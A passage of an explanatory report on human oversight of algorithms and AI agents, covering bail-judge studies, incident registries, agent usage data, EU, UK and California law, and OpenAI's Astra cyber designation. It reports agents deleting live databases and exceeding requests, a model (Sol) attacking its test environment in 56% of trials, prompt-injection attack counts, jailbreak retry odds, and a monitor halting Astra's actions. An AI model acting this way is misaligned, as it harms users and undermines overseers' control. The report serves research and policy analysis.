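On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, or about 15% of the average misconduct rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released defendants at random, though the 69% figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The algorithm only added up points for things like age and previous convictions, so a simple program can beat experienced professionals if its designers have checked its scores against what defendants later did. Nobody could check MiDAS's fraud findings this way, because the agency had no record of who had really lied.

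The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the rest and had similar experience and political affiliations, but they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Judges who did better in the first half of their cases tended to do better in the second half, so skill explains part of the difference.

The more accurate judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, these judges became more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence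 suggestive because they could not experimentally vary how judges reasoned.

The study tests a fairly limited form of review. Judges generally decided before the hearing, based on the written report. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges typically asked the defendant no questions. More time and a real conversation might have led to better decisions, or might only have given judges more chances to be misled.

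It also provides little evidence about the worst crimes. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent rearrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. But the weighting used the lowest available cost within each category, so a murder counted the same as an assault. A judge who was poor at predicting missed court dates but unusually good at recognising potential murderers would get little credit for that skill.

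Judges also have reasons to follow a recommendation other than its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A recommendation for leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

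More public attention does not necessarily improve outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual practice after the election, and defendant misconduct had hardly changed.

### Green's case against oversight rules

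Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human review can themselves cause harm. He examined 41 such policies and found that they assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency might comply by adding an official who approves whatever the algorithm recommends. Others call for meaningful human involvement or stress that officials may use their discretion.

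His first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. The research he reviews finds that people defer to wrong advice, struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is, and often make decisions less accurate or less fair when they overrule the algorithm. The later bail study fits these findings well.

Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose method the company kept secret, when sentencing offenders. The court had enough doubts to require written warnings about the score's limits, but it allowed the score, partly because judges would treat it as one factor among several and could disregard it. He argues that such reasoning shifts responsibility from the agency that chose a tool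 and the company that sold it to the person using it. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes the same shift after a crash.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. A public review would then decide whether they may adopt it. Michigan's agency would very likely have failed such a review, because it had no evidence that an unanswered questionnaire proved fraud.

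The evidence for the first objection is stronger than the evidence for the second. Experiments can measure how well people review decisions, but *Loomis* cannot show what the court would have done if judges had lacked discretion. The court might have banned COMPAS or found another reason to allow it. Without a rule requiring human involvement, some agencies might also automate completely, as one in Michigan did.

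The best evidence against Green's view comes from a case he discusses himself. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the program show wrong scores for some families. Staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score did not fit that information.

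Evidence from one county shows that oversight can work, but not that it usually does. A review before adoption would have missed this fault, which appeared only once the tool was in use. Review before adoption and oversight during use catch different problems, and Green's proposal allows both if an agency can show that its reviewers improve decisions.

### When human review lowers harm

The formula for expected harm near the start counts the errors that reviewers catch but not the correct decisions they spoil. If f is the share of correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly changes, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, review reduces harm only when

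p × r > (1 − p) × f

If the machine's error rate (p) is 2% and the reviewer catches half of the errors (r = 0.5), review helps as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions. If a better system lowers the error rate to 0.5%, the limit falls to about 0.25%. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful as the machine improves, even though automation bias tends to make them less careful. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled decision, the limit is ten times as high, so review is easier to justify where the machine's errors could be catastrophic.

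To meet this standard, a reviewer first needs relevant information that the machine lacks. The Allegheny staff had it, as did the officers who compared NORAD's screens with its sensors. But more information is not enough. The bail judges all saw details that the algorithm ignored, and most used them badly.

Reviewers also need time to use what they know. In *Green*, a university news item, Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Some decisions leave almost no time, as when a safety driver looks up a second before a crash. In such cases, people can do more by setting limits in advance or checking a system before anyone switches it on.

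A reviewer must have the authority to reject both the machine's answer and the rule behind it. Michigan's staff seem to have had little power over the rule.

Reviewers also need a reason to disagree. In the die-roll experiment, the human agents' consciences gave them one, and many refused to cheat even though obeying would have paid better. Most officials have a reason to agree instead if they must explain only their disagreements. Pressing reviewers to disagree more often would not solve this, because they could overturn more correct decisions. It would be fairer to judge them on both the wrong decisions they accept and the correct ones they overturn.

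An organisation could measure both by mixing cases with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work. It could include dangerous errors far more often than they occur naturally, to test reviewers on rare disasters without waiting for one. The results might somewhat overstate how well reviewers normally perform, since reviewers who see such errors every week will watch for them more closely than those who may never see one.

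## What incident records and usage data show across domains

Each case and experiment discussed so far concerns one system or one kind of decision. Databases of AI incidents cover hundreds of systems, so they might show whether harm is more often associated with autonomy or with capability. Several research groups have labelled such incidents by how involved people were.

### Labelling incidents by autonomy

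The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection drawn mostly from news reports, held more than 1,200 entries by October 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has classified more than 200 of them. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators independently assigned each incident one of three autonomy levels. Level 1 means nobody oversees the system at the time, level 2 means a human is on the loop, and level 3 means a human is in the loop.

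By these definitions, Michigan's fraud program was at level 1 and Tesla's Autopilot is at level 2. Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, would be at level 3, as would any program whose advice a doctor checks carefully. The levels are based on who was formally in charge, so a count of level 3 incidents would include both careful reviews and 20-second approvals.

The charts also show the number of incidents by sector. Information and communication has 82, followed by arts and entertainment with 35 and transport with 28. Health care has 15, public administration 13, finance 7 and defence 2. CSET did not choose these incidents at random, so the counts do not accurately represent the database or incidents worldwide.

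Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used CSET's classified incidents to identify six ways in which AI does harm:

- Harm by design: the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images.
- Misuse: a user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's wishes.
- Attacks: someone hacks or tricks a system.
- AI failures: the system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results.
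- Failures of human oversight: the people supposed to catch a mistake accept it.
- Integration harm: the system works as intended but does damage where it is used, like the Starbucks scheduling program that gave workers unpredictable hours.

She then applied the categories to a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In 48 incidents she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one.

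Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with what models can do, and that the way organisations design, test and deploy them matters more. Her examples show that a system can cause harm without being very capable, since many involve programs with a single narrow purpose. But she did not measure capability or calculate a correlation. Simple programs may account for many incidents because organisations have used them more widely and for longer.

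Not all of the 89 failures are evidence that low capability causes harm, either. One of Hoffmann's examples is an Arkansas program that allocated home care to disabled people and miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of them. Neither the agency nor the company that sold the program found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look. A correct program would have prevented the harm, but so might a caseworker with the power to restore the hours.

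The largest set of incidents labeled by autonomy is in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). Wang, Xiao and colleagues examined 695 failures involving AI agents, including chatbots, and the people who used or encountered them. They rated 453 incidents (65%) as low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each step, and 242 as high. All 12 types of failure they identified, such as exceeding a request or hiding where information came from, occurred at both levels.

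However, the failures took different forms. In some high-autonomy incidents, the harm reached people who had never used the agent, or nobody could undo what the agent had done. High-autonomy incidents made up half of the 38 cases in which users could not see what the agent was doing, but only 18% of the 224 in which they could not tell where information came from. Wang, Xiao and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because their sources cover only incidents that became public.

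Wang, Xiao and colleagues' autonomy labels also conflict with CSET's. If an agent does most of a task and a person approves its proposals, they call that high autonomy, but CSET would put it at its least autonomous level. The two sets of counts therefore can't be meaningfully added together.

### Two registries of agent incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It groups the records by the AI system's role and notes whether anyone was harmed. In most of the records without harm, researchers had only shown that harm was possible.

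| What happened | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the system's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only obtained a response from the system | 2 | 0 |

Taken literally, the table suggests that AI advice is more dangerous than AI action, while the registry's autonomy labels suggest the opposite. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, the share with actual harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. But the registry's detailed counts show that the incidents in these groups became public in very different ways.

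| | Assistant | Needs approval | Partly autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records with actual harm | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Share of records that are research demonstrations or vulnerability reports | 92% | 92% | 69% | 44% |
| Actual harm in the remaining records | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |

Security researchers usually report a weakness before anyone gets hurt, and their reports make up nearly all the records on assistants. Without those reports, most of the trend disappears. This does not show that autonomy is harmless, because accidents at every level of autonomy mostly enter the registry after they cause damage. The 86% figure for people acting on AI output probably has a similar explanation, since bad advice rarely makes the news until someone follows it.

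The registry also lacks the information most useful for testing the delegation account. Kumar and colleagues could not establish how much access the agent had to tools in any of the 487 records, and too few sources described the agent's authority or whether its actions were reversible. The results also depend heavily on who publishes. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the overall share of records with harm from 24% to 40%. Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

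The registry covers only generative AI and physical machines that act by themselves. It excludes simple programs, so Michigan's fraud program, Robodebt and Knight's router would not appear in it. Because it leaves out weak systems with wide authority, it cannot be used to determine whether capability or authority matters more.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compiled a second catalogue for the ROGUE-AI project. It contains 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an action chosen by a language-model agent did harm or helped an attacker. Researchers demonstrated 89 of these as attacks on commercial products, and 76 of those attacks used prompt injection, which plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, two involved prompt injection and 62 had no attacker.

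In those 62 incidents, agents doing what their task seemed to require ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Data loss was the most common harm in real incidents, occurring in 32 of them. The published attacks are therefore a poor guide to what has gone wrong in practice so far, although an attack may never appear among the real incidents if a company fixes the flaw after researchers demonstrate it.

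The most common causes of harm in real-world incidents were acting on the wrong target (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21), meaning a high-impact action for which a human process would have required confirmation or a limit. The first seems to reflect a lack of ability and the second too much delegation, but how they compare depends partly on how the project classified incidents that involved both. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong database has made a mistake and also had permission to delete. When a report gave several causes, the project chose the one closest to the agent's decision, which favours the mistake over the permission. Choosing the last missing safeguard instead would have moved some of these incidents into the unchecked authority group.

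AI models did most of the labelling. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, its labels matched in 66 incidents on whether there was an attacker and in 55 on the cause. Even if all six disagreements about attackers were mistakes in the same direction, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have had no attacker. The counts of causes are less certain.

### Why the counts are not rates

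ROGUE-AI's incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, or people may have used them much more. Journalists may also have become more interested in them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count combines all three:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

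High-autonomy systems could be more dangerous per use than low-autonomy ones, or equally dangerous, even though they account for fewer recorded incidents (242 compared with 453). Suppose people use supervised agents 10 million times and harm follows once in 100,000 uses, while they use unsupervised agents 500,000 times and harm follows once in 10,000. If every harm is reported, the supervised agents produce 100 incidents and the unsupervised ones 50, although the unsupervised agents are ten times as dangerous per use.

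Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then estimated how many such conversations took place, and in how many the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 |
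| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. Total harm still grew because the number of conversations tripled. The estimates rest largely on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every other chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a probability of about 59% that use had grown while risk per conversation fell. They also counted bad responses rather than people who were harmed.

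Reporting also differs between domains. Journalists favour sudden, dramatic events, and most organisations have no legal duty to report AI incidents. An agency that wrongly refuses small payments may never appear in a database. If it does, its refusals may count as one incident however many people they harmed. Kumar and colleagues, for example, give a whole campaign a single record regardless of how many victims it had.

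### How people use agents

Companies that sell access to models can see part of the total usage needed to turn incident counts into rates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own products on its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic then averaged the ratings for groups of similar tasks.

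| Task | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

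The examples come from the extremes of the risk and autonomy scales and show that a task can rate high on either one and low on the other. Few groups of tasks rated high on both. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls, including attempts to steal data, were safety tests, and it could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement. This is an upper limit, because checks showed that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. At least 270,000 calls therefore had no visible human involvement, though a person might have reviewed the results later. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample alone, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

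Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who trust the agent more. People seem to check individual actions least on the tasks where mistakes would be hardest to notice.

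Anthropic also measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases. If capability alone determined autonomy, each release should have caused a jump, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product also contributed. The smooth growth fits the view that people choose how much to delegate within the limits of a model's capability, but it does not rule out capability as a cause, since users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

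If competition turns tools into agents, people should come to approve fewer actions one by one. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it before they become experienced.

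All of this comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells these agents and argues in the study against rules requiring a person to approve every action. The ratings of risk and autonomy come from the same family of models that did the work.

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these data, because the incidents involve many companies' models, while the tool calls involve only Anthropic's. A single programming task can also take hundreds of calls, so the number of calls overstates how many separate jobs the agents did. We therefore can't conclude that coding is safer than other uses from the fact that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls but coding agents account for only 67 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents.

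### Rare disasters and expert opinion

Researchers would still learn little about catastrophes from better records of ordinary incidents. If they checked a million randomly chosen tool calls and found no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 3,000 disasters in a billion calls. Later calls might also come from more capable agents with wider permissions, so even a long safe record could become outdated.

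Forecasts therefore rely on judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to 24 kinds of AI risk. In several sectors, their ratings differ sharply from CSET's incident counts.

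| Sector | Incidents classified by CSET | Experts' view of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 82 | Among the highest |
| National security or defence | 2 | Among the highest |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | Among the highest |
| Arts and entertainment | 35 | Fairly low |
| Accommodation and food | 6 | Fairly low |

The two columns measure different things. CSET counted past events, while the experts judged how exposed each sector was and how badly it would be harmed. Armed forces can keep failures secret, and a misidentified aircraft matters far more than an offensive image. The experts could also be wrong about sectors where they have seen few failures.

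The experts ranked AI systems with dangerous capabilities at or near the top for severity. They estimated a 21.5% chance that this risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, the category closest to careless delegation, ranked 20th of the 24 risks.

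The ranking seems to favour the capability account for catastrophes, but the experts did not estimate how the danger would change if people gave the same systems less authority. Their definition of dangerous capabilities also included harm from misuse, from systems with the wrong goals and from accidents. The experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, and specialists may take their own subject more seriously than others would. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

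## How laws and company policies choose between use and capability

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules without reliable data on how often AI causes harm. The European Union restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Its AI Act puts extra duties on AI in certain fields, such as hiring and policing, and separate duties on the most capable models. The companies that build those models have also set their own capability thresholds.

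### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The prohibition depends on whether a person or a program makes the decision, so it applies however accurate the program is.

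Companies might try to avoid this rule by having one firm calculate a score and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

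The court took the three conditions in Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble includes measures that significantly affect someone and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover calculating a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.
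3. The effect must be legal or similarly significant. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. To close this gap, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The prohibition applies whether or not anyone complains. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must therefore comply, not just the lender. The German court still had to decide whether a national law on scoring provided a valid exception, though it seriously doubted that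 the law did.

This reasoning depends on how people use a machine's output, which is a better test of delegation than whether a person signed the decision. But it makes the agency's duties depend on its customers' behaviour. If one bank rejects nearly all applicants with low scores, while another investigates each one and lends to half, the same score could be a decision at the first bank and only advice at the second. The court did not specify how much a bank must rely on a score for it to count as a decision.

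### Changes in Europe, Britain and California

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automation could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

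National governments partly agreed with the critics. Their draft keeps the prohibition but also the easier test for contracts, according to an April 2026 note, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments settled their negotiating position that October, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own. The existing Article 22 therefore remained in force.

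Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided that they tell those people and let them object, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Strict limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so organisations cannot avoid the rules by having someone approve decisions without meaningful review.

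California moved towards more human review in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act. The Act, which takes effect in July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the result, and they may not use it if the reviewer cannot do so or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They must also notify the worker in writing. The Act does not define "primarily relies", according to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, so the amount of reliance matters but has no clear measure, as in the SCHUFA judgment.

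TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must bring their own evidence. The wording quoted by The National Law Review is weaker because it lets them use the data behind the system's output. Suppose a faulty scanner in a warehouse records only half of a worker's parcels, and a program recommends dismissing her. If a manager checks the scanner's records, they will support the recommendation. He would discover the fault only if he spoke to her or looked at other evidence, which the Act permits but apparently does not require.

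Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025 because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on users of harmless tools, according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). That version also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

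### High-risk uses in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly by its field of use. It lists eight areas in which particular uses of AI count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The essential services area covers credit scoring and decisions to grant, cut or reclaim public benefits. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk.

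Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and meet standards of accuracy. Under Article 14, they must also design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. The required oversight varies with the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a person does not have to approve every decision, and a human on the loop may be enough. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

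High-risk status depends on a system's role in decisions as well as its domain. A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence a decision, unless it profiles people. When the Commission considers adding a use to the list, it must also consider how autonomously the system acts and whether people can override it.

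None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. In June 2026, the Council adopted a separate omnibus law on AI that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. According to Digital Policy Alert, the law took effect on 27 July, days before the duties for the listed uses were due to start.

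### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, separately. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the number as

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

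Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of designated models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and they do not depend on what customers use the model for.

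Training compute is easy to measure before anyone tests a model, but it is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods can produce the same capability with less compute, and a model can do more if its user gives it better tools or more time to reason.

Under their own policies, AI companies test models directly for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs stronger safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses thresholds too, including the CB-1 and CB-2 levels for chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level requiring them. Waiting for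 proof could mean releasing a dangerous model without those protections.

### How OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same reasoning for Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, it confirmed the designation, its first at that level.

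According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them "without human intervention". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The threshold therefore treats the ability to act without human guidance as part of capability, but does not measure how much autonomy anyone has given the model.

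The tests became more realistic. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed only between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

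The published benchmark results come from a version of the model with special access for security work, not the default product. Testing that version suits a capability threshold, because safeguards can fail and someone might steal the model.

The designation required OpenAI to guard against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. The company trained Astra to refuse more requests and initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Refusals alone would not be enough, because people can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra and more than a 99% chance with Sol. Attempts are not really independent, and OpenAI has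 other filters behind the refusals.

To test for harmful actions, OpenAI gave Sol and Astra the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could also attack the surrounding systems. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it had already studied, so the result is weaker evidence about new situations. AISI's simulations also produced much less favourable results for Astra.

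OpenAI also runs a monitor that can stop Astra's actions, so a capability rule has led to a limit on autonomy. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review a flagged action before Astra continues, while for developers who connect to Astra through their own software, the task stops.

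OpenAI concluded that these safeguards were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. Crossing the threshold delayed the release and restricted access to the model, but did not prevent OpenAI from developing or releasing it.

### Two systems under the same rules

The rules differ most clearly in how they would treat a simple benefits program like Michigan's, if an EU country ran it, and a frontier model that only answers questions.

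| Rule | Simple benefits program | Question-answering model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies if no official really decides | Applies only if an organisation relies on its answers to decide about people |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Probably does not apply | Applies only if someone gives it a listed use |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Does not apply | Applies if it is among the most capable models |
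| Company thresholds | Do not apply | Apply if tests show dangerous abilities |

Article 22 would prohibit the program from finding fraud and imposing penalties by itself, unless a law authorised it. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise, so a government could probably authorise the program if it added safeguards. A right to human intervention would then protect only the claimants who knew about the decision, and many in Michigan never saw the notices. Article 22 might also not cover false findings that staff helped make.

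The AI Act lists decisions to reclaim benefits as high-risk, but it would probably not cover Michigan's logic trees. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. If the agency replaced the logic trees with a more accurate model that learned from past cases, the high-risk duties would apply from December 2027. The cruder program would therefore be subject to fewer legal duties, even though it could do more damage.

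If someone asks the question-answering model for help with a weapon, no organisation is making an automated decision about a person, and general conversation is not a listed use, so only the capability rules require the developer to look for the danger in advance. But using the same model to rank job applicants is a listed use, and Article 22 may also apply if the employer follows the ranking without checking it.

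None of these rules deals well with companion chatbots. A chatbot can make a teenager emotionally dependent even if it is not one of the most capable models and cannot provide information about weapons. California addressed this in 2025 with a law specifically on companion chatbots, which requires safeguards for children, as Elletson reported.

### Criticisms and replies

The main criticism of human review requirements, made by Ben Green, is that reviewers often approve whatever the machine recommends or overrule it badly. Defenders can reply that the better rules require more than a formal sign-off. EU data protection authorities advised in 2018 that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Regulators could enforce this by checking how long reviewers spend on cases and how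 often they disagree with the machine. But a reviewer can take her time, disagree occasionally and still be wrong, so regulators would also need to check some decisions independently.

Lists of high-risk uses have a different weakness, which is that they go out of date. Lawmakers wrote most of the AI Act's list before companies widely used software agents, and an agent that deletes a customer's database may not fall under any listed use. The Commission can add uses without new legislation, but only within the existing eight areas. But the stakes of losing a job or a benefit change much more slowly than the technology. With a fixed list, an agency can also see which duties will apply before it buys a system, and the list covers weak systems that no capability test would flag. The Act undermines this last advantage by excluding programs with fixed rules, though lawmakers could remove that exclusion.

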